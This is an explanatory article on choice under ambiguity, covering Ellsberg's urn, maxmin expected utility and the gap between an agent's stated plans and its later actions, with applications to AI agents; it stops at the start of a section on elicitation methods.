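# Stated preferences over ambiguous options and what AI agents actually do

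## Ambiguous options, preferences and decision policies

An ambiguous option is one whose outcome depends on events with unknown odds. A bet on a fair coin is not ambiguous, because the bettor knows the chance of losing, but a bet on a research project or against an opponent nobody has played before usually is. Economists and psychologists have studied how people choose among ambiguous options since the early 1960s, mostly with small bets on coloured balls, and researchers now put similar bets to AI agents (software, often built around a language model, that picks actions and carries them out). Researchers can easily ask an agent what it prefers, or have it write a plan before it acts. It is harder to establish whether the answer predicts what the agent then does, partly because people use the word "preference" for several different things.

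A choice involves risk when the probabilities of its outcomes are known, and ambiguity when they are unknown or only partly known. "Uncertainty" covers both, although some economists follow Frank Knight's 1921 book and use the word only when the probabilities are unknown.

### Ellsberg's urn

Most of the field goes back to a thought experiment in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). Ellsberg argued that in certain situations many reasonable people neither follow nor wish to follow the rules of choice that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. Under those rules, a person treats every uncertainty as though it came with probabilities, even when none are given.

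An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion nobody discloses. Someone will draw one ball at random. Four bets are on offer:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

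Ellsberg asked people to choose between betting on red and betting on black, and then between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow". Very often they chose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second, the two bets with known odds.

No single set of probabilities fits that pair of choices. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be a person's probabilities for the three colours. Choosing red over black means *r* > *b*. Choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" means *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, which simplifies to *b* > *r*. The size of the prize doesn't matter, since every bet pays either the same prize or nothing. A person who suspects that the urn holds few black balls has a good reason to bet on red, but that suspicion is also a reason to choose "red or yellow" afterwards. The opposite pair of choices (black, then "red or yellow") fails in the same way.

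Ambiguity aversion, the usual pattern, is preferring a bet with known odds to a comparable bet with unknown odds in a way that no single probability can explain. One choice of red over black is not enough to show it, because a low estimate of *b* would also explain that choice.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He put the questions to colleagues and acquaintances, with no money at stake, and then gave them time to reconsider in light of Savage's rules. Some changed their answers, but others kept theirs, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him. Later controlled experiments broadly supported Ellsberg's findings. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) cites a survey of 39 such experiments in which slightly more than half of the subjects, on average, counted as ambiguity averse.

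The pattern also depends on the odds. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, describe an experiment by MacCrimmon and Larsson that varied the share of red balls from 20% to 50%. Subjects violated Savage's rules most often when the share was 33%, where the known chance is in the middle of the unknown range. Ellsberg expected many people to favour the unknown odds when the known chance of winning was only one in ten, in the hope that the true chance was higher. Similarly, in experiments with losses, subjects disliked ambiguity about a small chance of losing but liked it about a small chance of escaping a loss. So the description "this agent is ambiguity averse" may be true for one range of odds and false for another.

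Ambiguity also does not require total ignorance. Ellsberg described it as depending on the amount, type and reliability of the information, and on how far the sources agree. Showing people two balls from an urn with an unknown mix of colours, one of each colour, made them slightly less reluctant to bet on it but hardly changed their pattern of choices. A decision can be more ambiguous with many contradictory expert reports than with a few consistent ones.

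### Independence and the sure-thing principle

People also depart from the standard theory when every probability is known, by violating the independence axiom. Chambers and Echenique (2026) state the axiom in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*. If a lottery *p* is at least as good as a lottery *q*, then for any lottery *s* and any λ strictly between 0 and 1, the mixture λ*p* + (1−λ)*s* is at least as good as λ*q* + (1−λ)*s*. To see the case for the axiom, suppose an agent chooses between *p* and *q* before a coin is tossed. On heads it gets the lottery it chose, and on tails it gets *s*. Since tails gives the same result either way, only the comparison of *p* with *q* should matter.

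Now compare two choices:

- $3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of $4,000
- a 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000

People commonly choose a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. Each lottery in the second pair is equivalent to a one-quarter chance of playing the corresponding lottery in the first pair and a three-quarters chance of nothing, so by independence the ranking should be the same in both pairs. If the utility of $0 is zero, the first choice means *u*(3,000) > 0.8 *u*(4,000). The second means 0.2 *u*(4,000) > 0.25 *u*(3,000), and multiplying by four gives 0.8 *u*(4,000) > *u*(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality. This is called the common ratio effect because both winning chances shrink by the same ratio.

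How serious the violation is depends on how it is measured. Chambers and Echenique used a standard non-expected-utility model, with other researchers' parameter estimates, to calculate how much the odds would have to change to remove the violation. Raising the chance of $3,000 from 25% to 27% was enough. The calculation covers only one model and four lotteries, but it shows that an agent can break an axiom outright and still behave almost as the axiom prescribes.

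Savage's sure-thing principle is the counterpart of independence for unknown odds. If two options have the same outcome in some event, that outcome should not affect which option a person prefers. In Ellsberg's urn, the event is drawing a yellow ball. Red and black both pay nothing on yellow, while "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" both pay $100 on it. Ignoring the yellow column of the table, the two pairs of bets are identical. Someone who chooses red over black should therefore choose "red or yellow" over "black or yellow", but people who choose red typically choose "black or yellow".

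Howard Raiffa used these choices to argue against ambiguity aversion in 1961, and Machina and Siniscalchi call his argument the standard one. Someone who makes the usual choices would presumably also prefer a coin toss between their two favoured bets (red, "black or yellow") to a coin toss between the two they rejected (black, "red or yellow"). But both tosses win with probability one half whichever ball is drawn, so this person strictly prefers one of two identical gambles. An ambiguity-averse person can reply that the argument depends entirely on the presumed preference between the tosses, and that disliking each ambiguous bet on its own is no reason to dislike a toss between them, because one bet wins exactly when the other loses and the ambiguity cancels.

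An agent can show one kind of violation without the other. It may assign a one-third probability to each colour in the urn, show no sign of ambiguity aversion, and still exhibit the common ratio effect because of how it treats certainty. Evidence that an agent, human or artificial, violates independence with known odds therefore concerns how it handles risk and does not settle how it handles ambiguity.

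### Maxmin expected utility

If people are not using one probability in the urn, they may be using many. Gilboa and Schmeidler put the idea into formal terms in 1989, under the name maxmin expected utility. The agent keeps a set *C* of probability distributions that it regards as possible, works out the expected utility of an option under each of them, and values the option by the lowest result:

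V(*f*) = min over *p* in *C* of Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*))

Here *f* is the option, *s* runs over the possible states (the colour of the ball), and *u* is utility. It then picks the option with the highest V.

For the urn, let *C* contain every distribution that gives red exactly 1/3, and set the utility of $100 at 1 and of nothing at 0. Red is worth 1/3 and "black or yellow" 2/3, since neither depends on the unknown proportion. Black is worth 0, because there may be no black balls. "Red or yellow" is worth 1/3, because all 60 non-red balls may be black. The agent therefore prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", which is the usual pattern. It avoids the contradiction by using one worst case for black and the opposite worst case for "red or yellow". The formula also supports the answer to Raiffa, since each of his coin tosses is worth exactly 1/2.

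When *C* is this wide, "red or yellow" is worth no more than red alone, although it pays in strictly more cases. A narrower set avoids this. If the agent thinks the chance of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2, black is worth 1/6 and "red or yellow" is worth 1/2, and the preferences stay the same. Ellsberg proposed a similar rule in 1961, which blends an agent's best estimate with its worst case. He wrote that people who follow it act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimate suggests, without actually expecting the worst.

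The approach describes only some people well. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a portfolio experiment with 154 subjects and the same structure as the urn: one asset paid off with a known chance of one third, and two others shared the remaining two thirds in unknown proportion. The paper fitted a generalisation of maxmin that weighs the worst case against the best. On average, the subjects were only mildly ambiguity averse. The generalised rule explained the choices of 42.9% of them better than a single probability did, while a single probability was better for 44.8%. No one rule describes everybody, and there is little reason to assume in advance that one will describe every AI agent.

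### Decision policies

The choices discussed so far were isolated, but an agent that acts over time needs a way to choose in every situation it may get into. A decision policy gives the probability of each available action after each possible history, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done up to some point. If the policy always selects the same action after a given history, that action has probability 1.

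Kuzmics and colleagues had people write down a small policy of this kind. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other held 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportion. Subjects would see two draws, with replacement, from the second urn before betting $10 on white, green or yellow. They had to choose a bet in advance for each of the four possible sequences. The most popular policy, chosen by 13 of the 27 subjects, was to bet on green after two greens, yellow after two yellows, and white after a mixed pair.

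Choosing white after a mixed pair is a mistake as a policy, although it looks like ordinary caution when each history is considered separately. A mixed pair is equally likely to come out green-then-yellow or yellow-then-green, whatever the urn contains. Following a mixed pair, someone who bets on green after one order and yellow after the other wins half the time for any urn, while white wins 49% of the time. Of the 27 subjects, 18 chose a policy that some other policy beats for every urn containing both colours, and maxmin applied to the policy as a whole would never select one of those. A maxmin agent that looked only at the bet in front of it, and still considered any mixture possible, would take white. The sample is small, and subjects may have found the task confusing, but the example shows that the same attitude to ambiguity can yield different behaviour depending on whether the agent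 evaluates single choices or whole policies.

For a language model, the probabilities in the definition are literal. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), a program draws one at random according to these probabilities, and the process repeats until there is an answer or an instruction to a tool. The same text can therefore lead to different actions on different runs. The history is all the text so far, including the instructions, the wording and order of the options, earlier results, and any reasoning the model has already written. Changing the wording therefore changes the history and may change the action probabilities. These probabilities also depend on the sampling settings, especially the "temperature", which controls how often less probable tokens are drawn.

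A single answer from such a system is one draw from a distribution, and a test for ambiguity aversion has to allow for that. A system that chose at random in both of Ellsberg's questions would produce the usual pair of answers a quarter of the time. Repeating the questions helps, because an agent that has one set of probabilities and makes errors, but chooses the better bet more often than not, cannot favour red in most runs of the first question and "black or yellow" in most runs of the second. Majorities for both are therefore evidence of something that a single set of probabilities with such errors does not explain.

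A model's statements about its preferences come from the same policy as its choices. A history that ends with the question "which bet do you prefer?" is different from one that ends with a live offer of the bets, and the definition of a policy doesn't require the response probabilities after the two histories to be related.

### Five things called a preference

Suppose an agent books deliveries for a shop. One courier has delivered 90 of its last 100 parcels on time. Another opened last week and has no record. At least five different observations could be called the agent's preference between the two couriers.

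- A stated ranking: someone asks which courier the agent prefers, and it names the established one.
- A hypothetical choice: someone asks which it would book if a parcel had to go out today. Nothing is booked, so this and the ranking are both stated preferences, answers from which nothing follows.
- A consequential choice: the agent books a courier, and has to carry out or live with the result.
- A plan: on Monday the agent writes that if the established courier is full on Thursday, it will try the new one.
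- An in-the-moment action: on Thursday the established courier is full, and the agent does whatever it does.

The in-the-moment action normally has real consequences too. Unlike a one-off booking, it follows earlier events, which may include the agent's own plan, and an agent can drop a plan when the time comes even if nothing unexpected has happened. Each of the other observations is also hard to measure well, since different ways of asking can yield different attitudes.

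Studies of ambiguity often observe only some of these. Ellsberg relied on hypothetical choices and saw an advantage in them, joking that with real draws people would turn out to have a favourite colour. He also quoted Savage's advice to ask a person "not how he feels, but what he would do", which is a reason to trust a hypothetical choice more than a ranking. From the answers he inferred, but did not test, a "presumption" that people who reject Savage's rules on reflection do not normally obey them in practice either.

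Kuzmics and colleagues had subjects make binding, paid plans and also answer an unpaid question about what they would have chosen without the two draws. Of the 17 who had planned to bet on white after either kind of mixed pair, 15 said they would have chosen white; of the nine whose plans fitted a single probability, two did. The hypothetical answers thus agreed rather well with the paid plans. But the experimenters carried out the plans, so no subject had to choose after seeing a mixed pair of balls. The experiment therefore did not test what subjects would do in the moment, which is what anyone relying on an agent cares about. When does an agent's ranking, its hypothetical choice, its choice for real stakes or its plan predict what it will actually do?

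## Why a plan and a later action can differ in theory

An agent can plan sincerely, learn nothing unexpected, and still prefer to abandon the plan when it is time to act. Ambiguity aversion can cause this conflict even if the agent makes no calculation errors and its tastes stay the same. A two-stage draw from Ellsberg's urn is enough to show how.

### The urn in two stages

The urn again holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and looks at it. If it is yellow, the agent wins $100 at once. If not, the agent learns only that the ball is not yellow, then bets on red or black and wins $100 if the bet is right. Before the draw, the agent can plan to bet on either red or black if the ball is not yellow. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) analyse this problem in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* for an agent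 that follows maxmin expected utility, which values each option by its worst case.

The plan "red" wins on red or yellow and the plan "black" wins on black or yellow, which are the two bets in Ellsberg's second question. If any mixture is possible, the worst-case chances of winning are 1/3 for "red" and 2/3 for "black". With each dollar treated as one unit of utility, the plans are worth $33.33 and $66.67, so the agent plans to bet on black.

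Now suppose the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. It updates by applying Bayes' rule separately to every composition it considers possible, a method called full Bayesian or prior-by-prior updating. If *n* of the balls are black, where *n* can be anything from 0 to 60, the drawn ball is one of 30 + *n*. The chance of red is 30/(30 + *n*), which lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is *n*/(30 + *n*), which lies between 0 and 2/3. At worst, a bet on red wins a third of the time and a bet on black never wins, so the agent now prefers red.

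The agent knew from the start that it might hear "not yellow", so the news can't be a reason to regret the plan. But the news does change how a shortage of black balls affects the bet. Before the draw, a shortage did no harm to the plan "black", because every missing black ball was replaced by a yellow one, which also won. Once yellow is ruled out, a shortage of black balls lowers the chance that a bet on black wins.

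The conflict disappears if yellow pays nothing. The plan "red" is still worth $33.33, but the plan "black" is worth nothing because there may be no black balls, so the agent plans to bet on red and later does so. For any yellow prize of *x* dollars between 0 and 100, the plan "red" is worth $33.33 (the worst case has no yellow balls) and the plan "black" is worth 2*x*/3 (the worst case has no black balls).

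| Prize if yellow | Plan "red" | Plan "black" | Preferred plan | Preferred bet after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $33.33 | $0 | red | red |
| $50 | $33.33 | $33.33 | tie | red |
| $100 | $33.33 | $66.67 | black | red |

The preferred plan thus depends on the yellow prize, while the later preference does not. The agent can also want to switch when it has partial knowledge of the mixture. If it is sure that the chance of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2, the plan "black" has a better worst-case chance of winning than the plan "red", 2/3 against 1/2. After the agent learns "not yellow", red has the better worst-case chance, 2/5 against 1/3, so the agent still wants to switch.

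An expected-utility agent, which uses a single probability for each colour, has no such conflict. Suppose it thinks that 40 balls are black and 20 yellow. The plan "black" then has a 60/90 chance of winning and the plan "red" has a 50/90 chance. After "not yellow", the chances are 40/70 and 30/70. Both comparisons depend only on whether black is more likely than red. Siniscalchi (2011) explains in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* that the yellow prize adds the same amount to both plans and so cannot change their order. Asking such an agent for its plan should therefore give the same answer as waiting to see its preference later.

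### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

What the maxmin agent does when it prefers red after "not yellow" depends on how it handles the conflict with its earlier plan. Robert Strotz distinguished two ways of handling such a conflict in 1956, for consumers whose tastes change over time, and the philosopher Edward McClennen developed a third in 1990. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* illustrates all three with Peter Hammond's example of someone who wants to try an addictive drug and then stop, but who will not want to stop after starting. A naive person starts and becomes addicted, a sophisticated person foresees this and never starts, and a resolute person starts and then stops as planned.

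In the urn with a $100 yellow prize, the three agents behave as follows:

- The naive agent plans to bet on black, fails to foresee the switch, and bets on red.
- The sophisticated agent foresees that it will bet on red. It treats the plan "black" as unavailable, says it will bet on red if asked for a forecast, and does so.
- The resolute agent plans to bet on black and keeps to that, even though red looks better to it when it has to choose.

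All three would answer "black" if asked which plan they would most like to see carried out, but they differ in what they expect to do and in what they do. A question such as "what is your plan?" could mean either "which plan do you prefer?" or "what do you expect to do?", and the sophisticated agent would answer these differently.

Only the sophisticated agent values pre-commitment. It expects to bet on red if left free, and that bet is worth $33.33 before the draw. Being bound to bet on black would give it $66.67 less the fee, so it should pay any fee up to $33.33, even though the fee is due whichever ball is drawn. Neither of the other agents sees a need to pay, because the naive agent wrongly expects to keep its plan and the resolute agent actually will. A refusal to pay therefore does not show whether an agent will keep its plan.

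A sophisticated agent that cannot commit to a plan in advance may avoid the later choice altogether. Siniscalchi's version of the problem includes a safe option that pays half the prize if the ball is not yellow and leaves the yellow prize unchanged. If yellow pays $100, the safe option is worth at least $50, so the agent takes it over a bet on red worth $33.33, although it would most prefer to commit to black. If yellow pays nothing, the safe option may be worth only $16.67, and the agent bets. Someone who saw only the first decision might think the agent disliked betting, when it was avoiding a later choice that it expected to make badly by its present standards.

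Both naive and sophisticated agents can end up worse off than necessary, whichever ball comes out. The naive case comes from *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008). The agent can either take a direct bet on "red or yellow" or pay a small fee to enter the two-stage problem. The naive agent pays the fee because it intends to bet on black. It then switches to red, which leaves it with the same bet it could have had for free.

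A sophisticated agent does not fall for this, but Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, constructs a problem in which it does no better. The agent first chooses between two options:

- Up: after a coin toss, it bets $100 on red or black if the coin lands heads, and on red or yellow if it lands tails. Choosing black or yellow also earns two cents, win or lose.
- Down: it wins $100 on heads with a black ball or tails with a yellow one, and gets one cent in any case.

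A sophisticated maxmin agent foresees that after Up it will bet on red however the coin lands, because two cents don't make up for the ambiguity of black or yellow. It therefore values Up at $33.33. Down is worth a cent more, because the coin gives it a winning chance of exactly one third for every mixture in the urn, so the agent takes Down. But going Up and betting on black after heads and yellow after tails wins in exactly the same cases as Down and always pays one cent more. A resolute agent follows this plan and gets the extra cent, but after the toss it makes a bet that it would reject if it considered only what could still happen. Jaffray's own calculation uses a related rule, Choquet expected utility, but maxmin over all compositions gives the same choices.

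### Why something has to give

Two properties would together rule out these conflicts. Dynamic consistency means following, at each later point, the plan that the agent judged best at the start. Consequentialism, in sequential choice, means basing each decision only on what can still happen. Both seem reasonable, but an agent with Ellsberg's preferences cannot have both in every problem.

In the urn example, consequentialism means that the choice between red and black after "not yellow" cannot depend on what yellow would have paid. Dynamic consistency requires the ranking of the plans to match that later choice, so the ranking cannot depend on the yellow prize either. The sure-thing principle requires the same thing, and people with Ellsberg's preferences violate it. Siniscalchi credits Savage with an early form of this argument and Paolo Ghirardato with a formal proof in 2002 that the two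 properties, together with some auxiliary assumptions, are equivalent to the sure-thing principle with Bayesian updating. One of those assumptions, called reduction, is that an agent judges a plan only by the prize it gives for each possible ball. An agent that also cared about when it had to decide, regardless of the prizes, would violate reduction, for example.

The same thing happens with known odds when an agent violates independence, as a two-stage version of the common ratio effect shows. The agent has a 75% chance of getting nothing and a 25% chance of getting to choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. At the start, these options amount to a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, and an agent with the typical preferences plans to try for the $4,000. If it reaches the choice, however, it prefers the certain $3,000. An agent can therefore break a plan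 without being ambiguity averse, so an experiment has to compare behaviour under known and unknown odds to tell the two causes apart.

Hammond turned these observations into an argument for expected utility in 1988. He required an agent to behave in the later part of a decision tree as it would if that part were a separate problem. He also required any two trees that offer the same set of gambles to lead to the same results. (He called this second condition "consequentialism", which is not quite how the word is used here.) According to Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, the two conditions imply that the agent ranks all gambles in a single order and obeys independence and a version of the sure-thing principle. Huntley and Troffaes derive similar conditions without assuming that events have probabilities or that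 rewards have utilities, so Hammond's conclusion does not depend on many formal assumptions, though it does depend on treating the later part of a tree as a separate problem.

Mark Machina rejected that premise in 1989. He described the consequentialist as "snipping" the tree at the present decision, discarding the rest and recalculating. If an agent's evaluation of one branch depends on what other branches offer, snipping changes the problem. The agent in the urn example preferred black because of how black combined with yellow. On Machina's view, after learning that the ball is not yellow, it may go on evaluating the complete bet, including the $100 it would have won on yellow. If it does, it still prefers black and is not tempted to switch.

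McClennen's resolute agent makes the same bet for a different reason. Lotito quotes him as saying that such an agent treats its evaluation at the start as "dispositive of evaluation in the future". It may rank red above black when it has to choose, but it acts on its earlier resolve. The bets alone would not distinguish this agent from Machina's. Their answers would differ if someone asked them, after "not yellow", which bet they now preferred, and the resolute agent's answer would be a poor guide to its action.

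Jaffray thinks the main problem with resolute choice is psychological. Game theorists would treat the agent at each time as a separate player, and a later player has no obvious reason to obey an earlier one. But these players are stages of one agent, share many of its interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. Jaffray therefore considers weaker forms of cooperation, such as each stage agreeing only to avoid actions that belong to no sensible overall plan. This does not always work, because actions that each belong to some sensible plan may together form a bad plan.

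An agent can also depart from expected utility by not ranking every pair of options. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1988 that an agent that drops independence but keeps a complete ranking gets into trouble in sequential choice, and that an agent can avoid this trouble by keeping independence and dropping the complete ranking instead. For example, an agent might prefer one bet to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every composition of the urn. This agent can't rank the plans "red" and "black", because red is better with few black balls and black is better with many. It still can't rank them after learning "not yellow". Bastianello and colleagues report a general proof that rules of this kind, with prior-by-prior updating, satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism.

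Under this solution, an agent with no preference between two bets may still have to make one of them. If it settles such cases by looking at the worst case, it becomes a maxmin agent and the reversal returns. If it picks arbitrarily, it may announce black on one occasion and bet on red on another without its preferences having reversed. Huntley and Troffaes found a related limit. Working backwards from the end of a decision tree can succeed without a complete ranking, but it then guarantees only that each acceptable plan continues with acceptable choices. Some choices that look acceptable later may not belong to any acceptable plan. A mismatch between plan and action is therefore weaker evidence against an undecided agent than against one with a definite ranking.

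### Foreseeing one's own choice

Siniscalchi (2011) accepts that an agent's plan and its later choices can conflict, and works out what a sophisticated agent does about it. He builds on Strotz's idea of consistent planning, in which an agent chooses the best plan among those it will actually follow. Nobody can directly observe an agent's beliefs about its own future choices, so economists had often described consistent planning as a game between several "selves" of the same person. Siniscalchi objects that this departs from the usual view of the individual as a single agent. He starts instead from an agent's preferences over whole decision trees, which an experimenter can observe before the agent enters any of them.

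Siniscalchi would compare three decision trees for the urn with $100 on yellow. After "not yellow", one allows only a bet on black, another allows only a bet on red, and the third allows both. A sophisticated maxmin agent ranks the black-only tree highest and is indifferent between the other two. It would like to be committed to black, but sees no benefit in having black available alongside red, so it must expect to choose red when both are available. Siniscalchi proves that, under suitable conditions, preferences of this kind fully determine a consistent planner's behaviour.

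The method assumes that the agent is sophisticated, meaning that it correctly predicts its later choices, and an observer cannot check this from the agent's initial preferences alone. If the observer already knows that the agent will prefer red later, the ranking of trees shows that the agent is sophisticated. Otherwise, the observer has to assume sophistication to infer the later preference from the ranking. A naive agent's ranking would also reflect an expectation about its later choice, but the expectation would be wrong, and the observer could discover this only by seeing what the agent later chose.

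### Updating to fit the plan

The agent could also avoid the switch by updating differently. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff developed rules that give up consequentialism so that the best initial plan stays best. Under one of these rules, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein work through with numbers, the agent discards the compositions that would make it change its mind. In the urn with $100 on yellow, it discards every composition with fewer than 15 black balls. A bet on black then has at least a 15 in 45 chance of winning, or one third. The worst-case chance for a bet on red is also one third, so the two bets tie and the agent is willing to go through with black.

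When yellow paid nothing, the same agent planned to bet on red, and it keeps all the urn's possible compositions under consideration. It therefore draws different conclusions from "not yellow" in the two problems, even though this is the same evidence about the urn in both. The agent's beliefs depend on its plan as well as its evidence, so an observer can't predict how it will update without knowing what other options it had.

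Some other updating rules keep consequentialism. Cheng (2021), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, compares prior-by-prior updating with maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the distributions that gave the highest probability to what the agent has observed. "Not yellow" is most likely if there are no yellow balls, so an agent using this rule concludes that all 60 unknown balls are black, and bets on black. With $100 on yellow, its action matches its plan. But with nothing on yellow, it plans to bet on red and then bets on black, so the conflict now occurs in this problem instead of the other.

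Cheng proposes a family of rules in between. A parameter α, from 0 to 1, controls how far the agent shrinks its set of distributions towards the most likely ones. In this example, the agent still considers it possible that there are as few as 60α black balls. If that number exceeds 15, the worst case for black is better than the worst case for red. The agent therefore bets on red if α is below one quarter and on black if it is above. At exactly one quarter, the bets tie. Every other value of α causes a conflict in one of the two problems, which is unavoidable for a rule that ignores the yellow prize after the draw. Two agents may thus agree about the possible mixtures and state the same plan, but act differently because they learn in different ways.

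### Rectangular sets of probabilities

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead kept maxmin and prior-by-prior updating but restricted the set of probabilities the agent starts with. They showed in 2003 that such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if the set is "rectangular" for the information it will receive.

To test for rectangularity, take the probability of each piece of news from one distribution in the set, and the probabilities that follow each piece of news from any other distributions in the set. Combine them into a new distribution. If every such combination is already in the set, the set is rectangular. In symbols, for possible pieces of news *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ and any distributions *P*₀, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ in the set *C*, the combination

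*Q*(*A*) = Σ *P*₀(*E*ᵢ) · *P*ᵢ(*A* | *E*ᵢ)

must also be in *C*.

The set for Ellsberg's urn fails the test if the agent will learn whether the drawn ball is yellow. The chance of yellow and the chance of red given "not yellow" both depend on the number of black balls. If there are no black balls, the chance of yellow is 2/3 and a ball that is not yellow is certainly red. If there are 60, the chance of yellow is 0 and a ball that is not yellow has a 1/3 chance of being red. Combining the 2/3 chance of yellow from the first case with the 1/3 chance of red from the second gives red a probability of 1/9, black 2/9 and yellow 6/9. That would mean the urn held only 10 red balls, but the agent knows it holds 30.

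Bastianello and colleagues make the set rectangular by adding all such combinations. The agent now allows the chance of yellow to be anything from 0 to 2/3 and, separately, the chance of red after "not yellow" to be anything from 1/3 to 1. The plan "red" is still worth one third of the prize, but the plan "black" is worth nothing because the enlarged set includes a distribution in which the ball is certainly red. The agent therefore plans to bet on red and later does so, which makes its action consistent with its plan.

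But enlarging the set removes the preference that the theory was meant to explain. Ellsberg's subjects liked "black or yellow" because 60 of the 90 balls would win. An agent with the enlarged set prefers "red or yellow". It even prefers a bet on red alone, which it values at one ninth of the prize, to "black or yellow", which it values at nothing, though it knows that red has half as many winning balls. Bastianello and colleagues accept this and describe it as a rational response to the extra ambiguity that the intermediate news creates. They also quote an objection by Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, who consider dynamic consistency compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect. The objection seems strong for the urn, because the agent has to act as if it had forgotten the only thing it knew about the mixture.

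The restriction matters less when the agent learns things in a different order. If it first learns whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular, because every prior in the set gives red a one-third chance and every split between black and yellow is possible. The agent can then keep Ellsberg's preferences and still follow its plan. An agent may therefore be consistent in one test and reverse itself in another that uses the same urn and prizes.

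### Is ambiguity aversion irrational?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude from problems like these that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after seeing an analysis of the decision, without any new information. Ellsberg's choices may pass this test as single bets. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that they fail once the person sees their consequences in a sequence of decisions, however the person handles the conflict between the plan and the later action. A naive agent pays for something it could have had for free. They give separate examples for sophisticated agents and for agents that update to fit their plans.

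The example for the latter involves a sunk cost. With amounts scaled to the prizes used here, the agent can pay a fee before the draw to raise the yellow prize from nothing to $100. It pays a $30 fee and then bets on black after "not yellow", but it declines to pay a $40 fee and then bets on red. Any fee has already been paid by the time of the bet and doesn't affect the difference between the two bets, so Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that the agent is basing its choice on an irrelevant past cost. This is a little unfair, because the bet changes with the yellow prize that the fee bought, and would change in the same way if the larger prize were free. But the agent can no longer win that prize when it bets.

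In his 2009 reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi answers that such behaviour is what giving up consequentialism means, so it is hardly an objection to doing so. He argues that a theorist can have any two of three things: complete freedom in describing attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism and dynamic consistency. Epstein and Schneider limit the attitudes, Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism, and Siniscalchi himself gives up dynamic consistency. He agrees that naive choice is irrational, and he has doubts about agents that perceive a different amount of ambiguity after the same news.

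The main disagreement is over sophisticated agents. Al-Najjar and Weinstein let the agent choose whether to bet before or after hearing if the ball is yellow, with the same prizes either way. A sophisticated agent would rather bet before, because it can then bet on "black or yellow" without later changing its mind. It would pay to avoid free information, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein think should embarrass any statistician.

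Siniscalchi replies that the agent is paying for commitment. The two options differ both in what the agent learns and in whether it can carry out its preferred plan, so the choice between them does not isolate its attitude to information. If the agent could bind itself to any plan, information could never harm it, because it could commit to ignoring the news. He also changes the example so that the news is useful. An agent that bets early can choose only "red or yellow" or black alone, while waiting also makes "black or yellow" possible. An agent able to commit would wait and get a bet worth $66.67. A sophisticated agent without commitment expects to bet on red if it learns "not yellow", so waiting is worth $33.33, the same as betting early, because the loss of commitment cancels the benefit of the news.

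Siniscalchi's account explains the behaviour well, but it is harder to say whether it also justifies it, since the need for commitment comes from the agent's own way of dealing with ambiguity. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is fighting a craving that reasoning can't remove, whereas a person can change how they think about an urn. Siniscalchi doubts that the distinction is so clear. He thinks that if someone has thought the matter through and still has both preferences, a theorist has to take those preferences as given, and that calling them irrational only expresses the theorist's own taste for consistency.

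In another reply, Klaus Nehring gives up more of the usual theory. He proposes that a rational agent facing ambiguity should look for choices that hold up well across the possibilities, and argues that which choices do so depends on the other options available. Changing preferences when the options change would then not be a fault. In *Rejoinder*, the two critics, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), acknowledge that the Bayesian approach leaves basic questions open, including what makes a belief reasonable.

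Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that people make Ellsberg's choices out of a habit from ordinary life. Someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have arranged them in their own favor, so it is sensible to be wary. People then carry this wariness into an experiment where nobody can manipulate the urn. If this is right, people who can plan several steps ahead should usually drop their ambiguity aversion once they notice that it makes them reverse their plans. Siniscalchi, however, expects some people to notice the conflict, think it over and keep their preferences.

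## What elicitation methods can and cannot recover

To compare an agent's preferences with its later actions, we first have to measure the preferences. An elicitation method is a procedure for measuring them, such as asking for a price or offering a list of choices. Each method relies on an assumption about how the agent treats the questions, and several common methods rely on parts of expected-utility theory. Those methods may work worst on agents that depart from the theory, which are the ones of interest here.

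### Matching probabilities

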